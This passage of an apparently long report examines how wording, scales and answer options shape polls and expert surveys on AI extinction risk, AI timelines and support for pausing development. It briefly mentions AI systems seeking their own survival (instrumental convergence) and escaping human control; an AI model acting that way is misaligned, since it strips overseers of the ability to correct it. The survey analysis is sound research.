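The median may exaggerate how many people changed their minds. Suppose 55 out of 100 people say 2 per cent and 45 say 1 in 30 million. The median is 2 per cent. If ten people move from the first group to the second, the median becomes 1 in 30 million, although the other 90 have given the same answer as before.

Answers can also differ widely when the question stays the same. In 2017 Spencer Greenberg, who runs online psychology studies, asked Americans how likely humans were to go extinct within 50 years. He offered 18 possible answers, six of them below 1 per cent. Two samples of over 200 people got the same wording, and their medians were 1 per cent and 0.00001 per cent, a 100,000-fold difference. FRI's gap is larger and its sample is probably steadier, but finding out how many of its graduates changed their estimates would require the full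 spread of answers from both rounds.

### Rewording a question about the end of the human race

Changing a question's wording has usually had a much smaller effect. In early April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Critics complained that the two questions before it had primed people to be afraid. One asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and the other mentioned technology leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity".

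YouGov ran a second poll on 7–11 April with 1,000 adult citizens. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the question about risks to after the one about extinction. It let people say that AI could not possibly end the human race, as 10 per cent did, and asked only the others how concerned they were. It also asked about eight other threats, including nuclear weapons and an alien invasion. The results hardly changed, with 18 per cent of people very concerned and 28 per cent somewhat concerned, compared with 19 and 27 per cent in the first poll.

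This is good evidence that the first result didn't depend on its introduction. It is weaker evidence about the effect of any single change, because YouGov made all the changes at once and used a different sample. Removing people who thought the danger impossible should have lowered the figure, and setting AI beside nuclear war might have raised it. The margin of error was about 3 points, so the poll could also have missed a small effect.

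The second poll also shows a much larger effect from naming a cause. YouGov first asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, without naming a cause, and 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned. When it later asked about nuclear weapons ending the human race, 66 per cent were. So at least 23 per cent of the sample were concerned about one way for humanity to end after saying they weren't concerned about its ending. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed event more likely than a broader one that includes it. A named cause is easier to imagine. Both versions of the question about AI named the cause, so comparing them can't show how much of the concern came from naming it.

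### Other names for extinction and for AI

The 2018 survey of 395 Americans also compared two ways of describing the outcome. Some people estimated the chance that humans would "go extinct" and others the chance that they would "be wiped out", and their answers did not differ significantly. With about 200 people per wording and a standard deviation of 23 points for the 100-year question, the survey could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 6.5 points. It could have missed a smaller effect, such as "wiped out" seeming more frightening because it suggests an attacker.

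The best-known experiments on AI vocabulary are now mostly of historical interest, because they took place years before ChatGPT. For a 2019 report on American attitudes, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe randomly assigned 2,000 people one of four terms: "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics". They showed everyone the same ten applications, such as Google Search and driverless cars, and asked which ones used that technology.

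The term affected the answers for nine of the ten applications, all but social robots, even after Zhang and Dafoe allowed for the number of tests. The differences were clearest for industrial robots, followed by Google Search and recommendations from Netflix and Amazon. People who saw "automation" ticked about one more application on average than those who saw "AI", and people who saw "robotics" ticked about half an application fewer. The term mattered more here than in the comparison of "AI" with "robots" that Dreksler and colleagues describe.

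But picturing the technology differently doesn't always change people's opinions. In another of Zhang and Dafoe's experiments, people said whether they agreed that "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" should be carefully managed. Their average answers differed by less than a tenth of a point on the scale, which could easily be chance. Since 82 per cent of the whole sample agreed, a word that made people slightly more cautious would have had little room to raise agreement.

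Changing the term affects answers more when the new term refers to something different. On a five-point scale, support for developing "high-level machine intelligence" was 0.24 points lower than support for developing AI. This probably isn't a framing effect, because people can, without contradicting themselves, welcome today's AI and have doubts about a machine that outperforms them.

### Five answers on pausing AI

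In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing certain large AI systems. In its first poll, YouGov told people about the letter and its signatories' fears before asking whether they supported a pause. In its second, YouGov randomly assigned people to the original question, a question with no arguments, or a version that added critics' objections. On 21 April, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults its own version of the question. It told them only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, gave the opposing view of other technology leaders, and let people say they were neutral.

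| Question about a pause, April 2023 | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll: the letter and its fears | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, second poll: the same wording | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, second poll: no arguments | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, second poll: the letter and its critics | 60% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities: milder wording, with a neutral option | 51% | 25% |

With the same wording, support for a pause was 69 per cent in the first poll and 61 per cent in the second. The first poll came soon after the letter, and its pause question followed one about machines overtaking human intelligence. Either could have raised support. The second poll randomly assigned each person one of three wordings, and support differed by at most 4 points between them, less than the gap between the two polls. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. That is probably right, but with about 330 people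 per version, the poll could easily have missed a real difference of 5 points.

The neutral option explains little of the lower support in Rethink Priorities' survey. In that survey, 24 per cent of respondents took neither side (20 per cent were neutral and 4 per cent didn't know), compared with 20 or 21 per cent in each version of YouGov's second poll. Among people who took a side, support was 67 per cent in Rethink Priorities' survey (51 out of 76) and 72 to 76 per cent across YouGov's three versions. That gap of 5 to 9 points is almost as large as the original gap of 6 to 10, so most of the original gap probably comes from the milder wording or the different sample.

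### A thirty-nine-point gap

Rethink Priorities found a far larger difference on a broader question, whether AI will do more good than harm. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 9 per cent of Americans expected more good, 41 per cent more harm and 46 per cent equal amounts. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48 per cent expected more good, 31 per cent more harm and 19 per cent equal amounts.

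Differences in wording and answer options could explain much of this. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which Rethink Priorities suspects made people imagine something hostile. Monmouth also offered fewer answers, so people who expected slightly more good than harm couldn't say so and may have chosen "equal". Rethink Priorities offered more degrees of good and harm, and the share choosing the middle answer was 27 points lower.

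The two surveys also differed on a question they asked in almost the same words. Monmouth found 55 per cent in favour of a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and Rethink Priorities found 70 per cent. Much of that 15-point gap must come from differences in the samples, the dates or the ways of reaching people. Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific, whose members may be more at ease with technology than most, and adjusting the results to match the population may not have corrected for that. So the 39-point gap in optimism is probably not all due to the question, and only a split-sample experiment could measure how much is.

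#### Likelihood, concern and worry

Rethink Priorities also suspected that YouGov's respondents had understood "concerned" in different ways. They might have meant that extinction from AI was likely, that it would be terrible, or that they worried about it a lot. Rethink Priorities therefore asked about likelihood and worry separately. Only 28 per cent of people worried at least a fair amount in daily life about the negative effects of AI, although "negative effects" covers far more than extinction. Answers about likelihood and concern also differed in YouGov's second poll, where 62 per cent thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity but only 42 per cent were concerned about it.

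People's answers seemed to depend heavily on the period the question covered. YouGov set no time limit and found that 44 per cent thought AI was somewhat or very likely to end the human race. When Rethink Priorities asked about the next 50 years, 22 per cent thought extinction from AI was moderately likely or more, and only 9 per cent did for the next 10 years. Some of the drop is logical, since less can happen in a decade. But Rethink Priorities asked the same people about both periods, so they could see that their answers ought to differ. Zhang and Dafoe had asked separate groups whether AI would create or destroy jobs, giving each group either no period or one of 10, 20 or 50 years, and found no clear difference between the groups. People may take much less notice of a time limit when they have no other to compare it with.

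Embarrassment could also lead people to understate their fear. Rethink Priorities asked people to guess what share of Americans thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18 per cent, twice the share who said so themselves. Respondents may have hidden their own fears, or they may just as easily have overestimated other people's.

### The polls of September 2026

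In September 2026, after leading figures in the industry had publicly warned about the technology, three American polls covered AI and human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll by the London company Public First for Politico. Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online on 13–15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 points, and asked how great a risk there was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, asked American adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival.

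| | Politico | Quinnipiac |
|---|---|---|
| Highest answer | Almost certain: 17% | Very concerned: 38% |
| Second | Significant risk: 20% | Somewhat concerned: 35% |
| Third | Moderate risk: 26% | Not so concerned: 14% |
| Fourth | | Not concerned at all: 11% |
| Share in the headline | Top three answers: 63% | Top two answers: 73% |

Politico asked about the size of the risk and Quinnipiac asked about concern, and the two needn't go together. "Potentially threaten" is also much weaker than "destroy". Some people might count an AI-designed virus that killed a tenth of humanity as a threat to human survival, though it would not destroy humanity. The polls therefore don't show that 10 per cent of Americans are concerned about a danger they don't think exists.

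The headlines depend just as much on which answers each pollster combined. Politico's 63 per cent includes everyone who chose "moderate". Without them, the figure would have been 37 per cent, and a newspaper could have reported that most Americans do not see a significant risk. Quinnipiac's 73 per cent includes the 35 per cent who were only "somewhat" concerned. Neither grouping is wrong, but a reader who sees only the headline can't tell that answers were combined.

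Quinnipiac's 73 per cent and YouGov's 46 per cent from 2023 measure different things, because YouGov asked about AI causing "the end of the human race". The 27-point difference is therefore not evidence of a rise, which would have to come from polls that repeat a question.

#### People or machines?

Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two per cent chose humans and 33 per cent chose agents. Another 2 per cent volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, and 12 per cent gave no opinion.

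CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This is consistent with only a third choosing AI acting by itself in the Quinnipiac poll, because Quinnipiac made people rank the dangers. Someone who is very worried about rogue machines but slightly more worried about terrorists would answer "humans" to Quinnipiac and still count among the worried in the CBS poll. Quinnipiac's figures therefore can't show how many people fear both. The CBS question was also about harm to people, which can fall far short of extinction.

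#### Pause, stop or slow down?

The three polls seem to conflict on what Americans want done about AI development. In Politico's, 48 per cent said AI was "good enough" and companies should pause development to reduce the risks, while 31 per cent wanted development to continue because of its benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

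The answer options could explain most of this gap. Politico's poll did not offer slowing down as an answer, so people who wanted AI companies to slow down had to choose between a pause and carrying on. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down and 30 per cent wanted them to stop. If about two-fifths of the first group would have chosen a pause, that would add 18 points to the 30 per cent and match Politico's 48 per cent. That split is only a guess, and the polls also attached different reasons to their options. Politico's option of a pause because AI is already good enough might attract people who see no need for better chatbots but don't particularly fear them.

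### Which features of a question matter most?

On this evidence, the numerical scale and the examples that come with it have by far the largest effect on estimates of small probabilities. The boxes, sliders and buttons in the AI Impacts poll also affected estimates, but far less. A figure such as "2 per cent" from a public survey can support the claim that people think extinction from AI is unlikely, but researchers need to know how the same people answer on another scale before they use it to calculate expected deaths or to claim that the public's estimate is close to the experts'.

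For questions without numerical answers, the answer options seem to matter most. Adding finer gradations of benefit and harm, offering a middle option such as slowing down, or including one more response category in the headline figure could each move a result by 10 or 20 points. No split-sample experiment among these polls varied the options alone, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Synonyms matter least. Replacing "extinct" with "wiped out", or "AI" with "robots" in a statement about careful management, made no detectable difference. Wording does matter when it changes the event, the period or the kind of machine that people have to imagine.

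A question's wording affects the percentage who choose an answer more than it affects which answer is more popular. Support for a pause ranged from 48 to 69 per cent across these questions, but a pause was always the more popular option. In the five versions from April 2023, supporters outnumbered opponents by between 26 and 56 points. In Politico's 2026 poll, a pause led continued development by 17 points.

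## Do experts' forecasts also depend on how they are asked?

AI researchers know far more about the technology than the public does, but their forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Most of the evidence comes from the AI Impacts surveys, which Katja Grace has led since 2016. She and her colleagues randomly assign people in the same sample to different versions of a question, which lets them measure the effect of wording more cleanly than they could by comparing two separate polls.

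### A year or a probability

Researchers can ask forecasters for the probability that an event happens within a set period, such as 25 years (a fixed-year question), or for the year by which that probability reaches a set level, such as 50 per cent (a fixed-probability question). A consistent forecaster could answer both from a single curve showing how the probability that the event has happened rises over time.

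Suppose a forecaster thinks that a machine better than people at everything has a 2 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it arrives within t years is then 1 − 0.98ᵗ. The table shows her answers at the points the 2016 survey asked about.

| Years from now | Chance that it has arrived | Format that asks about this point |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | Fixed probability |
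| 10 | 18% | Fixed year |
| 25 | 40% | Fixed year |
| 34 | 50% | Fixed probability |
| 50 | 64% | Fixed year |
| 114 | 90% | Fixed probability |

The formats ask about different points, but all six lie on the same curve. She answered that the chance reaches 50 per cent after 34 years, so she would contradict herself if she gave only a 30 per cent chance for the next 50 years, because the chance that something has happened by a given year can't be lower for a later year.

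*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that the question format affected AI researchers' answers to every date question in the 2016 survey and in the pilot studies. Respondents generally gave later dates when the question supplied the years. In the 2023 survey, each respondent saw only one format, so the format could affect the results without anyone contradicting themselves. Even so, the answers of two random groups from the same profession should have differed only by chance.

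Grace and her colleagues found no clear guidance on which format gives more accurate forecasts, so they averaged over both. They fitted a smooth rising curve from the gamma family to each respondent's three answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50 per cent.

Averaging the two formats keeps the headline figure from depending on an arbitrary choice between them, but it doesn't remove the error. If one format is accurate and the other gives dates 20 years too late, the average will be late too. The fitted curve also supplies dates that some people never gave. A researcher who answers 5, 10 and 20 per cent for the next 10, 25 and 50 years hasn't said when the chance will reach 50 per cent, or whether it ever will, but the curve assumes that it will.

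### Every task or every occupation

Grace and her colleagues found a much larger gap between forecasts for two descriptions of the same achievement. Most respondents in 2016 gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others gave dates for the full automation of labour, when "machines could be built" to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

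An occupation is a set of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation. The occupations definition is, if anything, easier to meet, because it requires only that someone could build the machines. A consistent group would therefore give the same date for both definitions, or an earlier one for occupations.

The researchers did the opposite. The table shows when they thought the chance would reach 50 per cent. The 2023 dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The survey's newest edition dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. Its figures here come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio.

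| Survey taken in | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In 2016, researchers who had studied in Asia and those who had studied in North America gave dates 44 years apart for the tasks question. Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" changed the forecast dates by more than that.

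The gap between the two forecasts has narrowed in years but widened in proportion. In 2016, experts expected full automation of occupations to take 2.7 times as long as machines that can do every task (122 years against 45). By the end of 2024, they expected it to take about four times as long (74 years against 18). Both dates have moved closer, so the trend doesn't depend on the wording. But a government using the survey to plan could conclude that it had two decades to prepare or seven, depending on which question it looked at.

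According to Portfolio, the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large, but thinks the different definitions and questions may contribute. The 2016 answers about individual jobs offer a clue, because the contradiction appears with a single occupation, the respondents' own. Researchers who had studied in North America expected machines to take 124 years to be able to do the job of an AI researcher, but only 74 years to outperform people at every task, which would include AI research. Among those who had studied in Asia, the figures were 109 and 30.

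Perhaps "task" makes people think of short, well-defined problems like the ones researchers use to test AI systems, while "occupation" makes them think of a particular person with clients, colleagues and legal duties. AI researchers also know the difficult parts of their own work in detail, and may be less aware of the difficult parts of other people's. Some people may have ignored the word "could" and estimated when employers would actually replace their workers, which depends on wages, laws and customers as well as on what machines can do. Cognitive interviews could show which of these readings is common.

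Later work also misreports the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the 69-year gap as a framing effect. But it says the tasks question was about machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That definition comes from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, and Grace and her colleagues deliberately replaced it with a more demanding one. A long gap would be reasonable under the old definition, because matching a typical worker in most professions is easier than outperforming every worker in all of them.

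Anyone who sees only the tasks date will also think that researchers expect full automation fairly soon. Earlier summary charts of the surveys showed only that date. A 2024 reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends combining the answers to the two questions and showing how widely individual forecasts vary. Combining the answers is fairer than dropping one set, but it produces a date that neither group gave, and a reader would learn more from seeing both dates.

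### Four questions about the worst outcome

The surveys' questions about extinction also vary. In 2023 each respondent got one of three versions at random. Everyone also divided their probability among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad".

| What the question asked about | Median, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% |
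| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing the same outcomes | 10% |
| High-level machine intelligence having "extremely bad" effects, such as human extinction | 5% |

Adding a 100-year limit did not change the median. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since people who expect machines to outperform them by mid-century may also expect any catastrophe to come within 100 years.

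The 10 per cent is harder to defend, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment. Deliberate misuse is another. The chance from loss of control therefore can't be higher than the chance from AI in general. Like the Americans whom YouGov asked about nuclear weapons, the researchers may have found a named cause easier to imagine.

A modest shift in answers can double a median, because people tend to answer in round numbers, which makes medians jump. In 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Once that share passes half, the median moves from 5 per cent to 10, so a shift of at most 13 points in the share was enough to double the median.

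The same caution applies to the newest edition, in which the median answer to the general question rose from 5 to 10 per cent. Across all three versions, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent, so the combined median would have fallen below 10 if two in every hundred respondents had switched to an answer below 10. The mean was 18.3 per cent for the general question and 18.2 per cent for the three versions together. This suggests that the wording made little difference on average, although a higher mean for one of the other versions could have offset a lower mean for the other.

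Forecasts vary far more among researchers given the same wording than between groups given different wordings. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of respondents to the December 2024 survey gave 1 per cent or less and a quarter gave 25 per cent or more. A newspaper that quotes only the median leaves out a 25-fold range within the middle half of respondents.

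### The objection to asking for a probability

Some critics object that anyone who asks for the probability of extinction, in any of these versions, has already assumed that extinction is the outcome worth discussing, that a number is the right way to discuss it, and that AI researchers are the people to supply one. Changing the time limit or the cause leaves these assumptions in place.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London argue that the AI Impacts survey treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that its questions hide researchers' uncertainty and leave no room for other ideas of what the risks are. They ran their own survey in June and July 2024 and analysed answers from 4,260 researchers who had recently published papers on AI or related subjects. One question was "What one thing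 most worries you about AI?"

O'Donovan and colleagues coded 3,718 written answers by hand, giving each up to three codes. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). Existential risk came sixteenth, at 3.4 per cent. They present these results as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets from the media and policymakers.

The 3.4 per cent leaves out some people with closely related fears. The full table of codes in Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* has separate entries for alignment and control (4 per cent), superintelligent or sentient systems (2 per cent) and disempowerment (1 per cent). Together with "existential risk", these codes would cover 10.4 per cent of respondents if no answer had more than one of them, about as many as malicious use. Some of those people had milder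 outcomes in mind, such as a loss of meaning at work. But AI Impacts asks about disempowerment and loss of control as well as extinction, so the "existential risk" code alone is too narrow to compare with its results. Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges that her team's judgment shaped the categories.

More importantly, as with the public, an open question doesn't show how likely researchers think a danger is. Every one of them could put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and still name misinformation as their main worry. The open question also frames the answers, because asking for "one thing" leaves out a person's second worry, however serious.

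AI Impacts' own survey supports this reading. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers how concerning various developments would be over the next 30 years. Eighty-three per cent found the spread of false information substantially or extremely concerning, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals and 43 per cent for an AI that causes a catastrophe. The same researchers gave a median 10 per cent chance of extinction or disempowerment. The two surveys' results differ largely because their questions did, so they don't show that the two professions hold opposite views.

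Other experts also rank dangers differently when the question changes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts picked the three of 24 areas of risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, with 26.8 per cent, and overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth. When experts rated how severe each risk was, overreliance ranked twentieth. Part of this difference could come from who answered, because everyone chose their top concerns but only experts in a given risk rated its severity.

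#### Researchers who objected to the survey

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes several researchers who disliked the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some questions required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build high-level machine intelligence, which not every researcher accepts.

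This is a fair criticism of the question about "extremely bad" effects. If a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that machines will ever outperform people at everything, and a 10 per cent chance that the effects would be extremely bad if they did, her overall estimate is 5 per cent, and quoting the 10 would double it. But the three questions about extinction or disempowerment refer only to future AI and don't ask anyone to assume it will outperform people at everything.

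Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part, complaining that the survey invited speculation about extinction without saying how or when it would happen or what the AI could do. His description is accurate, but more detail might not have lowered the estimates, since the one version of the question that named a mechanism, loss of control, had the highest median.

Dietterich also doubted that many respondents had carefully analysed the risk, and the survey didn't require them to justify their answers. In AI Impacts' replies to critics, Grace calls the numbers rough estimates, but argues that they matter because people used to claim that nobody who worked on AI was worried about extinction. A survey can refute that claim even if its percentages are poor forecasts.

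### Who answered?

Even with neutral questions, the results would be misleading if worried researchers were more likely to answer. Critics point out that AI Impacts has received money from organisations that see AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the survey had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She said she had ignored her own invitation, and suspected that junior people with less email were more likely to reply.

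AI Impacts replies that it wrote to everyone it could find who had published at six leading venues, about 20,000 people in 2023. Its invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It paid respondents $50 and sent several reminders. About 15 per cent took part. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent reached the final page, so few people quit in protest at the content. The team had also tested the questions on people who thought aloud as they answered.

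Its best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so are unlikely to have joined the survey to raise the alarm. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment was 5 per cent, the same as for the whole sample. Only about a tenth of all respondents said the subject particularly interested them.

This makes it unlikely that activists produced the 5 per cent, but it doesn't show what the 85 per cent of invited researchers who didn't reply think. If half of those who replied put the risk at 5 per cent or more, the survey establishes this view for only 7 or 8 per cent of the people invited. Applying the result to everyone invited assumes that those who didn't reply resemble those who did. The two differences that AI Impacts measured would skew the result in opposite directions. Women and people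 who had studied in Asia were both less likely to take part, but women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, while people who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates of the risk.

The University College London survey is more exposed to this problem. Its reported response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started. The 4,260 people in the analysis were unpaid and made up about 4 per cent of the 99,516 invited. AI Impacts had a response rate of 10 per cent in its December 2024 survey and analysed 1,580 answers. Portfolio reports that this survey probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to at the six venues.

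### Are experts steadier than the public?

On Zaller and Feldman's account, people who have thought a lot about a subject should be harder to sway. But people who work on AI haven't necessarily thought much about its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* also describes a survey of 111 AI experts, of whom only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence". This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival, because these help with almost any goal. The least concerned experts knew the fewest such concepts.

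That could mean that learning the concepts makes people worry, or that worried people seek out the concepts. The experts also tended to see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they can't. The public holds both views too, so two experts may interpret "future AI advances" as differently as two members of the public would.

On the evidence so far, experts make some of the same errors as everyone else. Naming a cause seems to raise their risk estimates, and rewording a definition can shift the dates they forecast by half a century or more. Nobody knows whether experts are as sensitive to the numerical scale as the college graduates whose median estimate of the risk from AI fell from 2 per cent to 1 in 30 million when the scale changed.

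AI Impacts doubts it. It argues that someone who means a tiny fraction of 1 per cent but feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, and that it is hard to see why they would write 5. The graduates' answers weaken this argument, because their median for extinction from any cause was exactly 5 per cent before it fell to 1 in 15 million. AI Impacts' better argument is that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers. They have presumably come across other rare events, and their estimates haven't fallen sharply. But people who dismissed the risk may have stopped thinking about it, which would leave the more worried ones in that group.

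The closest thing to a direct comparison concerns a different subject. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues used both date formats to ask 582 AI researchers and 838 American adults when AI systems would have experiences of their own. On the fixed-year questions, the median researcher gave a 25 per cent chance by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100, and the median member of the public gave 30 and 60 per cent. The two groups had similar expectations, but whether they were equally sensitive to the format depends on how much each group's answers differed between the two formats.

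No published study seems to have made that comparison for extinction. The four-group experiment that could separate the effect of the "1 in X" scale from that of the examples of rare events could also make this comparison if it included both AI researchers and members of the public. If the researchers' answers stayed near 5 or 10 per cent in all four groups while the public's fell to one in millions, there would be good reason to think expert estimates reflect more than how the question is asked. If the researchers' answers fell too, a median of 10 per cent from 1,500 researchers would be no safer to use in a calculation of expected deaths than a figure from the public.

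## Which messages change how people see AI risk, and by how much?

Campaigners, journalists and officials who want the public to take AI seriously have to decide which dangers to talk about. Some warn of extinction, but others think such warnings do harm by drawing attention away from biased decisions, misinformation and other problems that AI already causes. The editors of the journal *Nature* took the second view in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, an article that disputes their editorial, quotes its appeal to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

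This "distraction" claim can mean that people who hear about extinction become less worried about present harms, or that funders, newspapers and legislators spend their limited money and time on the wrong problem. Researchers can test the first version with a survey experiment, but testing the second requires evidence about budgets and agendas.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises several objections to the second version. The release of ChatGPT could have caused both the rush of investment in AI and the talk of extinction, in which case the talk didn't cause the investment. More investment also wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from dealing with current harms. The paper concedes that talk of extinction could be a distraction if it is very abstract, concerns only future systems and plays down the harms of existing ones.

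### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about individuals in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people. They used Prolific to recruit 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice.

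Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines, with short opening texts, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in style.

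Participants then gave three kinds of rating:

- **Capability:** how likely AI is to cause, or be capable of causing, a problem.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the problem is within the next ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant the problem would be if it happened.

If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who read the existential headlines should rate these harms lower than the control group, who read nothing. The table shows how far their ratings differed from the control group's. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so they adjusted the p-values for the number of tests.

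| Rating | Study | Scale | Difference from control group | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks, capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate harms, capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harms, likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
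| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harms, impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven differences for immediate harms were also increases, but only one was clearly larger than chance would produce. Reading about extinction may have made some people warier of AI in general.

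A statistically non-significant result doesn't prove that a message had no effect, but the unadjusted p-values in the article can be used to estimate roughly how large a distraction effect the experiments could have missed. In the third study, the results for the three ratings of immediate harms are compatible with a fall of at most about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale and a rise of up to about 0.4. A large distraction effect is therefore very unlikely, but the study doesn't rule out a tiny one.

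The exception is the second study, where readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. Perhaps bias and misinformation seemed smaller compared with the end of humanity. The third study, run three weeks later to check the earlier results, found a small rise instead. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points, which could easily be chance. It might also matter that half of the second sample was British, and that participants in the second study rated one statement about each kind of outcome, while those in the third rated all of them.

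The University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi as saying that respondents were "much more worried about present risks". The ratings support a narrower claim. Respondents thought AI was less capable of causing existential risks than immediate ones, and that existential risks were less likely, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. The likelihood question covered only the next ten years, which favours problems that already exist. Someone who expects AI to escape human control in 2050 would give that risk a low likelihood rating but could still be worried about it.

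Participants in the experiments also read very little and answered immediately afterwards. Five headlines can't reproduce years of news coverage, in which one subject may replace another. By 2024, many people in the control group had probably heard warnings about extinction too, so the experiments only tested the effect of slightly more exposure.

The ratings also didn't require people to choose between the two kinds of risk, so someone could give both 8 out of 10. Governments have to divide limited money between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against the idea that talk of extinction distracts individuals from other AI risks, but leaves open whether such talk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

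### The case for talking about jobs and children

Warnings about extinction may not make people care less about other harms, but in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) still advise campaigners against using them. They believe that AI could cause human extinction and want the public to demand regulation, but they think campaigns should start with harms closer to home.

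A study on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

The study aimed to find the messages most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Everyone answered 15 questions, each showing four messages drawn at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Each person saw each message about three times, so the study did not compare groups who had read different messages. The method, called maximum difference scaling, is good at separating messages that people would all rate 4 out of 5, because it makes them choose.

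But it measures only how messages compare with one another. In each question, people pick one message as "most compelling" and one as "least compelling". A message picked equally often as each scores zero, and the two kinds of picks balance across all 18 messages. Some messages must therefore score above zero and others below it, whether all of them would persuade people to act or none would. The test had no control group, so it can't distinguish these cases.

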